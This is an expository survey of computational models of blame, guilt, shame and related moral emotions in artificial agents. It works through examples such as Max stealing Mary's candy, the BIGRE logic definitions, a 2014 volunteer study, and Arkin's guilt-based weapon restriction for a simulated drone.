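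Suppose Max borrows Mary's bicycle and leaves it unlocked outside a shop, where the probability of theft is 0.9. Going back for the lock would have reduced this to 0.1 at an extra cost of 2. If N is 10, his blameworthiness is (0.9 − 0.1) × (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.64. Taking the bicycle home would have reduced the probability to 0 at an extra cost of 5. That gives (0.9 − 0) × (10 − 5) ÷ 10 = 0.45, so his blameworthiness stays at the higher value, 0.64.

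The formula handles the accident and the threat without special rules. If there was a 2% chance that the candy Max picked up was Mary's, his blameworthiness for taking hers is at most 0.02. If the robber forces him to steal the candy and refusing would have cost him 9, his blameworthiness is 1 × (10 − 9) ÷ 10 = 0.1. The robber's blameworthiness can be close to 1, because Mary would have kept her candy without his threat.

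Blame in this theory is always for a particular outcome. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if a man doesn't pull a lever. If he pulls it, five of them will die anyway, but the sixth will die with a probability of only 0.2. If he does nothing, he isn't blameworthy for the five deaths, because he couldn't have prevented them. His blameworthiness for the sixth death is 0.8 if pulling the lever has no downside.

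This leads to a problem with groups. Suppose many fishermen overfish and the stocks collapse. If each had good reason to believe that the others would overfish anyway, his own restraint would have made almost no difference, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. But together they could have prevented the collapse, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest judging the group as a single agent, but they leave open how to divide its blame among the members.

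The formula for blame doesn't include intention, so someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people is fully to blame for the death of the one person it hits, even though he didn't want it. Praise does require intention. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

This definition lets the 2013 agent examine its own motives. For example, say Max values saving his wallet at 0.6 and restoring honesty at 0.3, but stopping the robber means missing an ice cream he values at 0.5. He would have gone for the ice cream if his wallet had been safe anyway, but he would still have stopped the robber to save his wallet if honesty would have been restored anyway. So he intended to save his wallet but not to restore honesty, and he earns no praise for restoring it. If he had also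 valued restoring honesty at 0.6, either reason would have been enough alone, and the definition would count both outcomes as intended.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also measure praise against a default action, usually doing nothing. Otherwise Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival merely because he didn't shoot him.

### What the agent believed and what it knows now

Max's blameworthiness of 0.64 is based on the probabilities before he went into the shop, so it is the same whether or not the bicycle is there when he comes out. An agent that appraises its action afterwards knows more. If a thief took the bicycle and the lock would have stopped him, the probability of theft becomes 1 without the lock and 0 with it, and Max's blameworthiness rises to 0.8. If no thief came by, the lock would have made no difference and Max's blameworthiness falls to 0, even though he was just as careless.

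Judging an agent only by what he believed at the time would be too lenient. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a driver who has had several beers, thinks an accident unlikely and runs over a pedestrian. In another, a doctor who was too lazy to read a drug's warning about heart conditions prescribes it to a patient who has one, and the drug kills the patient. They recommend judging the doctor by the probabilities he *should* have assigned, given the information available to him. Their formula accepts any probabilities, so someone still has to decide what the agent should have known.

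The rules of the 2013 model use the agent's beliefs after the action, not its forecast. But the forecast already contains some of the missing information, because it lists the values each plan would violate. A programmer could save that list and check it after the action. If the list included honesty, Max knew his plan would violate it. Otherwise, the program would still have to work out whether he should have known, since he may not have thought his plan through.

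The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that the emotions of someone who causes harm don't depend only on fault. In his best-known example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander feels, however sorry they may be. Other people will try to console the driver, but they would think less of him if he got over it too easily.

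Seen this way, the 2013 model's treatment of accidents is easier to defend for the agent's own emotions than for other people's. The model uses the same condition, a violated value, for both self-reproach and reproach. When Max takes the wrong candy by mistake, it makes sense for him to feel bad about it, although "self-reproach" may be the wrong name for the feeling. It makes less sense for Mary to reproach him as if he were a thief.

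Williams also introduced the term "moral luck" for cases in which people's moral standing seems to depend on things they didn't control. Thomas Nagel developed the idea with examples such as two equally careless drivers, only one of whom hits a child in the road. Most people would blame that driver more.

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested how outcomes and mental states affect judgments of wrongness and blame. In one of his stories, described in the review article *Moral judgment as information processing*, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class with a partner. Cushman independently varied whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed the welding would do so, and whether the partner got burned. How wrong people thought her action was depended on what she wanted and believed, and hardly at all on the outcome. How much they blamed her depended on both her mental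 states and whether she had caused a burn.

After acting, an agent could therefore judge whether the action was wrong based on what it believed and wanted at the time, and then decide how much blame it deserves by also considering the result. The 2013 model has only one variable, blameworthiness, for both judgments.

It is less clear that designers should copy the effect of outcomes on blame. In the experiments of *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, this effect fell by about half when the same people judged both the lucky and the unlucky case. This suggests that part of the effect is hindsight bias, which people correct when they can compare the two cases. Their views on punishment depended on the outcome whether they judged one case or both. The judge's emotions can also affect punishment. In a study from *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, people told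 to share the victim's pain punished accidental harm more severely but didn't consider it more wrong.

Whether to include such effects depends on what the agent is for. Mao and Gratch distinguish descriptive models of how people judge from normative models of how people should judge. A character in a story may be more believable if it blames the unlucky driver more. A program that advises on real disputes should probably avoid hindsight bias.

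Even a purely descriptive model would have trouble with another of Cushman's findings, which *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* calls "blame blocking". When someone tries to harm a person and fails, people blame him *less* if the victim then comes to the same harm by other means than if no harm happens at all. It seems that once people have found a cause for the harm, they give less weight to the failed attempt. None of the three models reproduces this. Mao and Gratch's model counts a failed attempt almost like a success, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's number depends only on the earlier probabilities. In the 2013 model, the result depends on whether the designer lists an attempt as a violation.

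### Judging someone else's action

Max has access to his own goals, beliefs and plans, but Mary has to infer them. Mao and Gratch's rules work well when people discuss an action before carrying it out, as the lieutenant and the sergeant do. The rules assume that the speakers are truthful, but Mao and Gratch note that people are good at taking credit and deflecting blame in conversation. If a sergeant objected to every order just to protect himself, the program would conclude that his superior had coerced him.

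When nobody has said anything useful, the program compares the observed actions with a library of known plans and picks the plan that best explains them. It also assumes that people know the usual effects of their actions unless there is evidence that they don't. This default is reasonable, but it works against anyone who makes an honest mistake. If Max silently takes the wrong candy, Mary has no evidence that he thought it was his.

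The outcome of an action can shape what people think the actor had in mind. *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on moral judgment, describes this as "backwards inference". The company story may show this effect. Ten of the 30 participants thought the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, although he had said he only wanted profit. A program that reasons only from motives to blame can't use the outcome to infer what the actor had in mind.

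Blame also depends on who is judging. Li and colleagues found that people gave more weight to intentions when someone else was the victim, and more weight to outcomes when they imagined being the victim. If this holds generally, Mary should care less about Max's reasons for taking her candy than a bystander would. In the 2013 model, however, she and the bystander use the same rule for reproach. Mary's lost dinner with Max can add distress, which combines with her reproach to produce anger, but it doesn't change the reproach itself.

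Differences in values create a further difficulty. Suppose Max stops the robber out of loyalty to the old lady, who is a friend. Mary values honesty but doesn't care about loyalty. Under Battaglino and colleagues' definition, she shouldn't admire him, even though he restored a value she holds, because he didn't act for its sake. The definition seems too strict, since people can admire a rescue without sharing the rescuer's exact reasons.

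When Mary blames Max, she applies her own values, whatever his are. If he grew up in a family where everyone helped themselves to each other's sweets, he may not realise that Mary considers this stealing. She still reproaches him as strongly as she would someone who knew. None of the three models accounts for whether the actor knew the standard he was breaking, though one could treat Max's ignorance like the doctor's and ask whether he should have known better.

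## Which emotion follows, and do people agree with the models?

Once Max has stolen the candy and both he and Mary hold him responsible, a program still has to work out what each of them feels. Battaglino and colleagues' model assigns Max self-reproach. Marsella and Gratch's EMA model and a logic for social robots both assign him guilt. The three use different rules. Their results are similar for an ordinary theft, but differ when the victim doesn't mind her loss or when someone causes harm without doing anything wrong.

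### Three ways to get from a theft to an emotion

In the 2013 model, a violated value is enough for self-reproach or reproach, while anger also requires a failed goal. EMA has no separate values. Each state of affairs has a utility, a number for how much an agent wants or dislikes it, and a likelihood. The program also records who deserves credit or blame for the state, and it repeats the evaluation from other agents' points of view. The version that Gratch and Marsella published in 2004 has two rules that involve blame:

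- If someone is to blame for an outcome the agent dislikes, the agent feels anger. The intensity is the size of the outcome's utility *for the agent*, multiplied by its likelihood.
- If the agent is to blame for an outcome that someone else dislikes, the agent feels guilt. The intensity is the size of the outcome's utility *for the other person*, multiplied by its likelihood.

Gratch and Marsella illustrate the model with Dr Tom, an oncologist, and Jimmy, an eleven-year-old who has inoperable cancer and is in extreme pain. Morphine would relieve the pain, but Tom believes it may also hasten Jimmy's death. Tom gives an earlier death a utility of −100 and believes Jimmy gives it only −20. If Tom administers the morphine and is certain that it shortened Jimmy's life, then by the two rules he feels guilt with an intensity of 20. Because this version allows anger at oneself, he is also angry at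 himself with an intensity of 100. His guilt depends on how much he thinks Jimmy minds, whereas in an OCC-based model his self-reproach would depend on how much he himself values prolonging life.

A designer can add moral rules to EMA by making Max dislike having stolen, but the program then treats the rule as one more preference. In the 2009 version, anger requires somebody else to blame. If Max does something he dislikes and nobody else minds, the program labels his state sadness, as it would if he had lost his wallet.

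The third approach defines emotions in a modal logic, which has operators such as "agent i believes that". Pellier, Adam and colleagues (2016), in *Une architecture cognitive et affective orientée interaction*, use one in CAIO, a software architecture for robots that talk with people. Guiraud and colleagues had developed this logic and called it BIGRE, after belief, ideal, goal, responsibility and emotion. An ideal is something that ought to be true according to the agent's moral or social norms. Two of the definitions are:

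Guilt(i, φ) = Ideal(i, ¬φ) ∧ Bel(i, Resp(i, φ))

Reproach(i, j, φ) = Ideal(i, ¬φ) ∧ Bel(i, Resp(j, φ))

Here φ stands for any statement, such as "Mary has lost her candy to a thief", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, agent i feels guilty about φ if i's ideals require φ to be false and i believes that it is itself responsible for φ. If i believes that another agent, j, is responsible, i reproaches j. Six more emotions follow the same pattern:

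| Agent i's attitude to φ | i believes itself responsible | i believes j responsible |
|---|---|---|
| i has the goal that φ | Rejoicing | Gratitude |
| i has the goal that not φ | Regret | Disappointment |
| φ is an ideal of i's | Moral satisfaction | Admiration |
| Not φ is an ideal of i's | Guilt | Reproach |

The intensity of each emotion comes from the priority of the goal or ideal in its definition. This avoids the 2013 model's trouble with effort, because effort plays no part. But the definitions are short partly because they assume responsibility has already been established. Before a robot can use them, it needs another procedure, such as Mao and Gratch's rules, to decide whether Max was responsible.

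Three variations on the candy story show how the approaches differ. The table leaves out any pleasure Max gets from the chocolate.

| | 2013 model | EMA (2009) | BIGRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max steals a candy that Mary wanted | Max: self-reproach. Mary: anger | Max: guilt. Mary: anger, if she can still do something about it | Max: guilt. Mary: reproach and disappointment |
| Max steals a candy that Mary didn't want | Max: self-reproach. Mary: reproach | Neither feels guilt or anger | Max: guilt. Mary: reproach |
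| Max buys the last candy in the shop, knowing that Mary wanted it | Max: nothing. Mary: distress | Max: guilt. Mary: anger, if she can still do something about it | Max: nothing. Mary: disappointment |

Marsella and Gratch added the condition about control after studies evaluating their earlier version. If Max has already eaten the candy and Mary can't get another, EMA now makes her sad but not angry.

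The second case counts against EMA's rule for guilt, because people feel guilty about things that bother nobody else. Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, cite research in which breaking a diet was one of the most common causes of guilt. In the third case, EMA seems to predict guilt too readily. Max might feel sorry for Mary, or a little uncomfortable, but he has done nothing wrong by most people's standards.

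Marsella and Gratch could reply that the label matters little, because in EMA the agent's response depends on the underlying variables and the label is mainly a convenience, for instance for choosing a facial expression. This reply is adequate if the character's behaviour looks right whatever its state is called, but not if two situations that people tell apart have the same variables.

### Guilt and shame

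Like Battaglino and colleagues, Pellier and colleagues use two names for an agent's negative judgement of itself. Their table of definitions has "Guilt", while their French text lists *honte* (shame) instead. Most psychologists regard guilt and shame as different emotions, though they disagree about how the two differ.

In an influential account by June Tangney and Ronda Dearing, guilt is about what a person did and shame is about what the person is. A guilty Max thinks he did a bad thing, while an ashamed Max thinks he is a thief. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* explains that Tangney and Dearing consider guilt more useful because people find it much harder to change themselves than to undo an action. Guilt therefore leads people to apologise and make amends, while shame leads them to avoid others or lash out.

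Miceli and Castelfranchi doubt Tangney and Dearing's distinction between guilt about an act and shame about the whole self. A person can feel guilty about *being* selfish or cowardly, and can be ashamed of one particular defect without condemning their whole self. They also criticise the evidence, because many of the studies use a questionnaire called TOSCA. Its shame items are mainly about condemning oneself and withdrawing, while its guilt items are about one's behaviour and making amends. If such a study finds that guilt goes with making amends, that result comes partly from how the questionnaire defines guilt. In several studies, TOSCA's guilt scale also had little or no relation to actual feelings of guilt. These are good reasons to distrust findings that rest on TOSCA alone, but they don't show that the distinction is wrong.

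Miceli and Castelfranchi propose that guilt concerns a person's responsibility for harm, and shame concerns the gap between who he is and who he wants to be. This explains why people can be ashamed of their looks or of a disability, for which they aren't responsible. It also explains how Max can feel both emotions about the same theft, guilt because he wronged Mary and shame because the theft shows that he isn't the honest person he hoped to be.

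Researchers have also proposed that an audience affects shame and guilt differently. According to *A Comparison of the Social-Adaptive Perspective and Functionalist Perspective*, Smith and colleagues found that public exposure was associated more with shame than with guilt, both for moral transgressions and for incompetence. *Real-Time Elicitation of Moral Emotions Using a Prejudice Paradigm* describes a similar result by Finger and colleagues. In stories about moral transgressions, an audience raised people's ratings of shame and embarrassment but had no significant effect on guilt.

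Even so, people report feeling shame when they are alone. Miceli and Castelfranchi conclude that an audience is typical of shame but not necessary for it. In *Shame*, Adam and Longin (2013) deal with private shame by letting a person be his own audience. Their example is Mathilde de la Mole, the noblewoman in Stendhal's novel *The Red and the Black* who loves a carpenter's son. She is ashamed only in front of herself as long as nobody knows, but once she thinks that others know, even wrongly, she is ashamed in front of them too.

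Adam and Longin base their logic of shame on a theory by Castelfranchi and Poggi. In the theory's main example, a doctor is ashamed in front of a patient because he doesn't know about a new medicine. This requires four conditions:

1. The doctor believes that the patient believes he doesn't know the medicine.
2. The doctor believes that, in the patient's view, not knowing it makes him a bad doctor.
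3. The doctor believes that he and the patient share the standard that he should be a good doctor, and that both of them are aware of this.
4. The doctor wants the patient to think he is a good doctor.

The first condition requires a belief about another person's belief, which BIGRE's definition of guilt doesn't. In symbols, it is Bel(i, Bel(j, F)), where i is the doctor, j is the patient and F is the doctor's ignorance. If Max believes that nobody saw him take the candy, he can feel guilty but not ashamed in front of Mary. If he finds out the next day that she was watching, he can become ashamed although nothing about the theft has changed. A program therefore has to repeat its appraisal whenever the agent's beliefs about its audience change, not only after the agent acts.

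Adam and Longin's logic also has an operator for what will be true after everyone learns a certain fact. Max can use it to work out, before stealing, that he would be ashamed if Mary heard about the theft. Some psychologists hold that imagining such a reaction is enough to feel shame, but Adam and Longin follow Castelfranchi and Poggi, who consider this shame only imagined. In the 2013 model, it would be part of the forecast.

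Under the four conditions, the doctor may think the medicine is too new for any good doctor to know, and still be ashamed because the patient thinks a good doctor would know it. Miceli and Castelfranchi reject this, although Castelfranchi also co-wrote the theory behind the conditions. They argue that a person who considers the judgement mistaken might be embarrassed, disappointed or resentful, but not ashamed. A programmer has to choose between these views, because a program that follows Miceli and Castelfranchi must check what the doctor thinks of himself as well as what he thinks the patient thinks of him.

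Game theorists draw a related distinction between preferences. Battigalli (2008), in *Guilt, Shame, and Games with Belief-Dependent Preferences*, models simple guilt as a dislike of letting others down. In a second form, guilt from blame, a person dislikes others thinking that she *meant* to let them down. With shame, she dislikes others thinking that she is bad or chose a bad action. Shame and guilt from blame both depend on what the others know when the game is over. If Mary never notices that her candy is gone, Max has no reason to expect shame or guilt from blame, but he may still dislike having let her down.

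By any of these accounts, the state that the 2013 model calls self-reproach or shame is closer to guilt. The model doesn't represent the person Max wants to be or his beliefs about what Mary knows. The closest it has to an audience is d, the degree to which society shares a value, but d is the same whether Max steals the candy in front of his family or alone.

Besides a new rule, adding shame to the model would require giving Max an ideal of himself that his actions can count against, such as "I am an honest person". The program would need a threshold for how many thefts contradict that ideal. To be ashamed in front of Mary, he would also need beliefs about what she has seen and what she concludes from it.

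### Anger, contempt, admiration and gratitude

The same problem of act and person comes up when agents judge each other. In the 2013 model, anger requires a personal loss as well as reproach, so Mary can reproach the robber who attacks the old lady but can't be angry with him. This seems wrong as a description of many people, who get angry about injustices to strangers. A designer can fix it by giving Mary the goal that old ladies keep their necklaces, but then has to foresee every kind of victim she might care about. EMA has the same difficulty, since Mary has to dislike the outcome before she can be angry about it. BIGRE has no anger, and records her loss and her disapproval as two separate emotions.

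Contempt is missing from all three. *The Moralizing Effect* lists it with anger and disgust among the basic emotions towards others that moral psychologists had mainly focused on. A model could treat contempt as a counterpart of shame, replacing a low opinion of oneself with a low opinion of another person. Mary would then feel anger about Max's action and contempt for his character. The 2013 model can't represent this. If Max steals from Mary ten times, she reproaches him each time but never comes to believe that he is a thief. To do so, she would need a lasting record of his character and a rule for when his actions change it.

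Admiration and gratitude both respond to something good that another agent has done, and an agent can admire an action without benefiting from it. Mary admires Max for stopping the robber although she gains nothing. For gratitude, the definitions disagree about whether a benefit is enough. In BIGRE it is:

Gratitude(i, j, φ) = Goal(i, φ) ∧ Bel(i, Resp(j, φ))

Suppose Max is grateful to Mary whenever he wanted a candy and believes that she is responsible for his having one. This definition is too broad, because it also makes him grateful to a shopkeeper who sells him a candy at the normal price. The 2013 model is too narrow, because its gratitude includes admiration for restoring a violated value. If Mary gives Max her candy, she has restored no violated value, so in the model he feels joy but no gratitude. The model needs to be changed so that a gift can lead to gratitude.

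*Relation of Trust and Social Emotions* takes a middle position on gratitude. Its logic requires that the other agent's action was praiseworthy and brought about something the grateful agent wanted, but no value has to be at stake beforehand. The definition in words doesn't specify whose standards make the action praiseworthy, but the formula uses those of the agent who performed it. Suppose Charlie steals a candy for Max because Charlie believes friends should do such things for each other. By the formula, Max can be grateful even if he disapproves of stealing. In BIGRE, he would feel both gratitude and reproach, and in the 2013 model, he would feel joy and reproach.

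### Forty-two people and three stories

Battaglino and Damiano tested the value-based model in 2014 by comparing its output with what 42 Italian volunteers expected story characters to do and feel. Each participant read a short story on a website and saw a picture of how the main character ranked his values. The researchers asked participants to put themselves in the character's place, as if in an acting class. Participants then chose one of two actions and any fitting emotions from a list of twelve.

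In the first story, Wallace must decide whether to give his cousin Charlie the key to the rose nursery. A story editor based it on the scene in which Ophelia must choose between lying to Hamlet and being disloyal to her father. The second story is about Tom, a bullied schoolboy, and his classmate Pier, who took over Tom's position as director of the school newspaper by lying. In the third, Mark must choose between a post as a judge in New York and moving with his wife and baby to Italy, where she has accepted her dream job.

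The model gives Charlie the key, humiliates Pier and stays in New York. Over the three stories, 81% of the participants' choices matched. The agreement on emotions was much weaker:

| Story | Participants who chose the model's action | Emotions in the model's output | Other emotions that participants often chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 69% | Shame 47% | Pride 26%, remorse 23% |
| Tom | About 81% | Gratification 27%, pride 26%, joy 21%, shame 14% | Reproach 25%, anger 15% |
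| Mark | 97% or more | Joy 45%, distress 31%, shame 26%, remorse 23% | Hope 33%, fear 23%, gratification 21% |

The emotion percentages add up to more than 100 because participants could choose more than one. The figures for Tom include only participants who chose revenge.

The first story is the fairest test, because participants answered it before the website showed them the model's answers and a score. In that story, 29 of 42 people chose the same one of two actions as the model, compared with an average of 21 if everyone had guessed. Guessing would produce 29 or more matches about 1% of the time, so the agreement is probably real, but it is modest.

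The higher scores in the second and third stories are harder to interpret. Everyone read the stories in the same order, and Battaglino and Damiano say that participants came to understand how the game worked. Almost everyone had Mark stay in New York without his wife and baby, including 97% of those who didn't share his ranking of happiness above family. By then, many participants may have just looked at the picture and protected whichever value was higher.

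That simple rule gives the model's answer in all three stories because the joy and distress partly cancel out, and what remains favours the higher-ranked value. For Mark, staying in New York scores 1.5 points higher if losing a goal counts as much as achieving it. The result is the same with the priorities in Battaglino and Damiano's text and the slightly different ones in their diagram. So the 81% is some evidence that people expect characters to act on their values, but it doesn't show that people expect them to do so by forecasting emotions, as the model does.

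The participants' own values could also have influenced their choices. Battaglino and Damiano checked this by asking which value each person preferred, and found no significant difference between those who shared the character's ranking and those who didn't. With 42 people, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Participants also answered this question after all three stories, when they had already seen the model's answers.

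### What people thought the characters felt

The emotions test the model more directly, since the ranking alone doesn't reveal them. The results are better than they first appear, because participants chose the model's emotions two to five times as often as the others. In Wallace's story, 47% chose shame, the only emotion the model gives him, while the other eleven emotions averaged 9%. The model's emotions averaged 22% in Tom's story and 31% in Mark's, compared with 10% and 14% for the rest.

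But no emotion reached a majority in any story, and some of the disagreements are more than noise. Battaglino and Damiano count Tom's story as a success because participants chose joy, pride and gratification. The model also predicts shame, because Tom's revenge violates the value of pity, but only 14% of participants chose it. Perhaps people think a boy who has just got even with a bully doesn't feel ashamed, or at least not yet.

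Reproach and anger were also common in Tom's story. Battaglino and Damiano consider this consistent with the model, because Pier's lies would already have made Tom angry. That is plausible, but it makes the comparison more lenient, because an emotion can then count as a match if it fits any part of the story.

In Wallace's story, participants who refused Charlie the key chose pride significantly more often than those who handed it over, although the model doesn't produce pride in that case. One who refused explained that he would be proud of being loyal to his uncle. The designers had given Wallace loyalty to Charlie, so this participant added a value of his own.

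BIGRE would handle this case better. If Wallace holds honesty as an ideal and believes he is responsible for having been honest, he feels moral satisfaction, whether or not anyone was dishonest before. He can also feel guilty about letting Charlie down. But he would also feel moral satisfaction every time he paid for his shopping. Some logical versions of OCC avoid this problem by requiring that the agent expected not to live up to the ideal, for instance because doing so was difficult. Wallace could then be proud of refusing his cousin but not of paying for groceries.

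Remorse was the other surprise in Wallace's story. In the model it requires a failed goal, and Wallace has none. The participants who chose it wrote that he had done something wrong or betrayed his uncle. Battaglino and Damiano suggest that people treat keeping to their standards as a kind of goal. A simpler explanation is that the list of twelve emotions included shame and remorse but not guilt, so anyone who thought Wallace would feel guilty had to choose something else. In everyday use, remorse is mostly about having done wrong, and OCC's requirement of a failed goal is a technical addition. According to *The Moralizing Effect*, people also don't consistently separate "guilt" from "shame", so part of the 47% for shame may be guilt as well. If so, the participants agreed with the model more than the figures show, and differed from it mainly in which word they used for the emotion.

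In Mark's story, a third of participants chose hope and nearly a quarter chose fear. They wrote that the family might get back together, or might have problems without him. The model's ten rules cover only what has already happened, so they can't produce either emotion, though OCC itself includes both. Appraising a completed action apparently also requires considering what might happen next.

The website may have made people's answers more similar to the model's, because it followed OCC in describing each emotion by its target and the kind of judgement it comes from. Participants read, for instance, that pride comes from judging an action praiseworthy, which is part of the theory they were helping to test. The stories also left out much of what the model is supposed to handle. For example, no plan could fail, so participants didn't have to say how Wallace would feel if he gave Charlie the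 key and Charlie couldn't open the door.

The study used a small convenience sample, and many participants often played video games. Battaglino and Damiano call the evaluation preliminary and planned a larger one in which costs and probabilities vary. They also wanted to add an irrelevant value to the story for some participants, to help test whether people reason about what an action violates or just pick the highest value mentioned.

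### Attributed emotions, felt emotions and language models

All 42 participants described what a character would feel. This is the right comparison for a designer of story characters, because an audience has to find the character believable. Their answers are weaker evidence about what people feel after breaking their own rules.

Studies of people's own emotions suggest that a single label often doesn't capture what they feel. In the prejudice experiment of *Real-Time Elicitation*, participants took association tests while an experimenter observed them, and afterwards they reported shame and embarrassment. *Real-Time Elicitation* offers several explanations. The participants may have confused the words, or the experimenter's presence may have acted as an audience. "Pure" guilt may also be rare, with most guilt about a social transgression including some shame or embarrassment. If so, a program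 that gives Max only guilt or only shame after the theft leaves out part of the emotion. EMA is better suited to mixed emotions than a program with one rule per violation, because it evaluates every consequence of an action separately and can attach several emotions to it.

Researchers can now give the same kinds of stories to large language models, which have no explicit rules for appraisal. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) examines the link in the opposite direction, from emotion to moral judgement. The study added emotions to descriptions of moral situations and had seven models rate how acceptable the behaviour was, from 1 to 7. Positive emotions such as pride raised the ratings, and negative ones such as fear lowered them. When the models had to answer yes or no, the added emotion reversed up to 20% of their judgements. More capable models were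 less susceptible.

In the appraisal models, the judgement comes first and the emotion follows from it. If Max is proud of stealing the candy, his pride doesn't make the theft any more honest. An emotion can reasonably inform the judgement in some cases, since a character's guilt may be a clue that he knew he was doing wrong. But positive emotions raised the language models' ratings and negative ones lowered them even when the facts stayed the same. This could affect a repeat of the 2014 experiment with language models in place of volunteers. If Wallace's story mentions that he is nervous or cheerful, that word could change how wrong the model rates his choice, and therefore which emotion it predicts he will feel afterwards.

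## How can the emotion change what the agent decides next?

In the 2013 model, Max's self-reproach for stealing the candy does not affect his next decision. Only the moral goal that the theft creates can lead him to make amends. Other designs connect the emotion, or the judgement behind it, directly to what the agent does next. In some, the emotion or judgement removes options or determines when the agent reconsiders a plan. In others, it changes how much the agent values an outcome or gradually trains the agent to behave differently.

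### Taking options away

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype that uses guilt to change a robot's behaviour during a mission. The robot is a simulated military aircraft that loses the use of its weapons as its guilt rises. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes the mechanism in detail.

Their robot judges its actions both before and after carrying them out. Before it fires, an "ethical governor" checks the attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, estimates the collateral damage, and blocks the attack if it is prohibited. After it has fired, the ethical adaptor compares the damage it can observe with that estimate. If the damage exceeds the estimate by more than a set threshold, the adaptor adds guilt according to this formula:

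guilt added = a × (β − θ)

Here β is how much guilt the situation should cause, θ is the robot's own guilt threshold, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1 that is lower for more important missions. To get β, the program adds up four kinds of damage, each multiplied by a weight, and an amount that depends on input from the human operator:

| Damage | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | infinite |
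| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military importance allows | 25 |

In the example from Arkin and colleagues, an unmanned helicopter with guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun patrols two areas. It bombs an enemy unit and expects no harm to civilians, but two civilians die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The mission is of medium importance, so a is 0.75. The calculation leaves out θ and the operator's input:

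guilt = 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

Each class of weapon has a guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest. With its guilt at 57.75, the helicopter can no longer use its bombs. In the second area it attacks with missiles, and again more civilians die than it had predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100, so it can no longer use any weapons, but it can continue reconnaissance.

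The adaptor stores guilt as a single number, which can only rise during a mission. The restriction ends when people review the mission afterwards, or when an operator overrides it and accepts responsibility. It makes sense that guilt doesn't fade here, because if it wore off within an hour, the robot could use its bombs again while the fault that caused the error was still there.

But the adaptor doesn't correct that fault. Arkin says in *Moral Emotions for Robots* that the aim is to make events that cause guilt less likely to recur, yet in the example the helicopter makes the same kind of mistake twice. If its map was out of date, the map is still out of date when the helicopter switches to missiles. The adaptor limits the damage a further mistake can do, and eventually stops the robot from firing at all. Arkin and colleagues planned for the post-mission review to add new prohibitions, but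 they hadn't implemented that part.

The formula itself has problems. Two civilians died, but the example counts the excess as a single step. If both deaths counted as excess casualties, the guilt would be 0.75 × (2 + 100 + 25) = 95.25, which is almost the maximum. Importance also reduces guilt twice, because the target's importance determines how much damage is "excess" and importance also lowers a. On a mission of high importance, a is 0.5, and the same attack adds only 38.5.

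Arkin and colleagues took the formula from Smits and De Boeck, two psychologists who used it to predict how likely a person is to feel guilty in a given situation. In the original formula, a negative result only means that guilt is less likely than not. The adaptor uses the result as an amount of guilt, and a negative amount would contradict the rule that guilt can only rise. Arkin and colleagues call their prototype a proof of concept and say they chose its numbers arbitrarily. The simulation shows that the restrictions take effect as designed, but not how well they would work on a real aircraft.

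The adaptor also adds guilt only for unintended effects, because the governor is supposed to stop wrongful attacks beforehand. If the robot correctly predicted two civilian deaths and fired anyway, its own assessment would add no guilt. If Max had this design, he would feel guilty after taking Mary's candy by mistake, but not after a theft that went exactly as planned, unless Mary complained.

### Deciding when to think again

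An agent program often has several plans it could carry out and no rule for choosing between them. In *Emotions as Heuristics for Rational Agents*, Steunebrink, Dastani and Meyer (2007) argue that a model of human emotions can supply rules of thumb that narrow this choice. *Emotions in Rational Decision Making* describes one such rule, in which an agent's hope and fear about its current plan determine whether it keeps that plan or makes a new one.

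Suppose Max is walking to the shop to buy Mary a replacement candy. As long as his hope outweighs his fear, he keeps walking and doesn't reconsider. When he sees that the shop's lights are off, his fear rises and he stops to look for another plan. Max needs much less computation this way than the 2013 agent, which compares every plan for every goal. But while he is hopeful, he may walk past a friend who would have given him a candy.

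Here the program stores an emotion about a plan, and the emotion affects only whether the agent deliberates. Max's options and values stay the same. The emotion ends when the plan does, because once Max has bought the candy he has nothing left to hope for or fear.

Hope and fear concern the future, so a judgement about a finished action can affect them only indirectly. For example, after Mary refuses to give Max her candy, he might be more afraid that Tom will refuse too. *Emotions in Rational Decision Making* also considers how backward-looking emotions, including gratitude and displeasure, influence an agent's practical reasoning. If Mary and Charlie both want Max's help and he has no other reason to prefer either, gratitude for something Mary did last week could lead him to help her. A designer would then have to decide how long the gratitude lasts, since a past favour has no clear end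 point as a plan does. The gratitude could end once Max has returned the favour, or fade with time.

### Putting guilt into the payoffs

An agent's guilt can also change which outcomes it prefers. In *A Formal Theory of Moral Agents* (2017), the logician Emiliano Lorini shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below are an example that fits his definition, with Max's payoff first.

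| | Mary cooperates | Mary defects |
|---|---|---|
| Max cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Max defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Max gets more by defecting whatever Mary does, and the same is true for Mary. So both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each.

Lorini then gives the players a norm of fairness based on the philosopher John Rawls. Under this norm, an outcome is as good as the payoff of whoever does worst in it. Mutual cooperation is worth 3, mutual defection is worth 1, and the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other are worth 0. A player's guilt is:

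guilt = κ × (the best value the player could have achieved, given what the other did − the value of the actual outcome)

The number κ (kappa) measures how sensitive the player is to the norm. The part in brackets is the player's degree of responsibility. As in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's theory of blame, it depends on what the player could have done instead.

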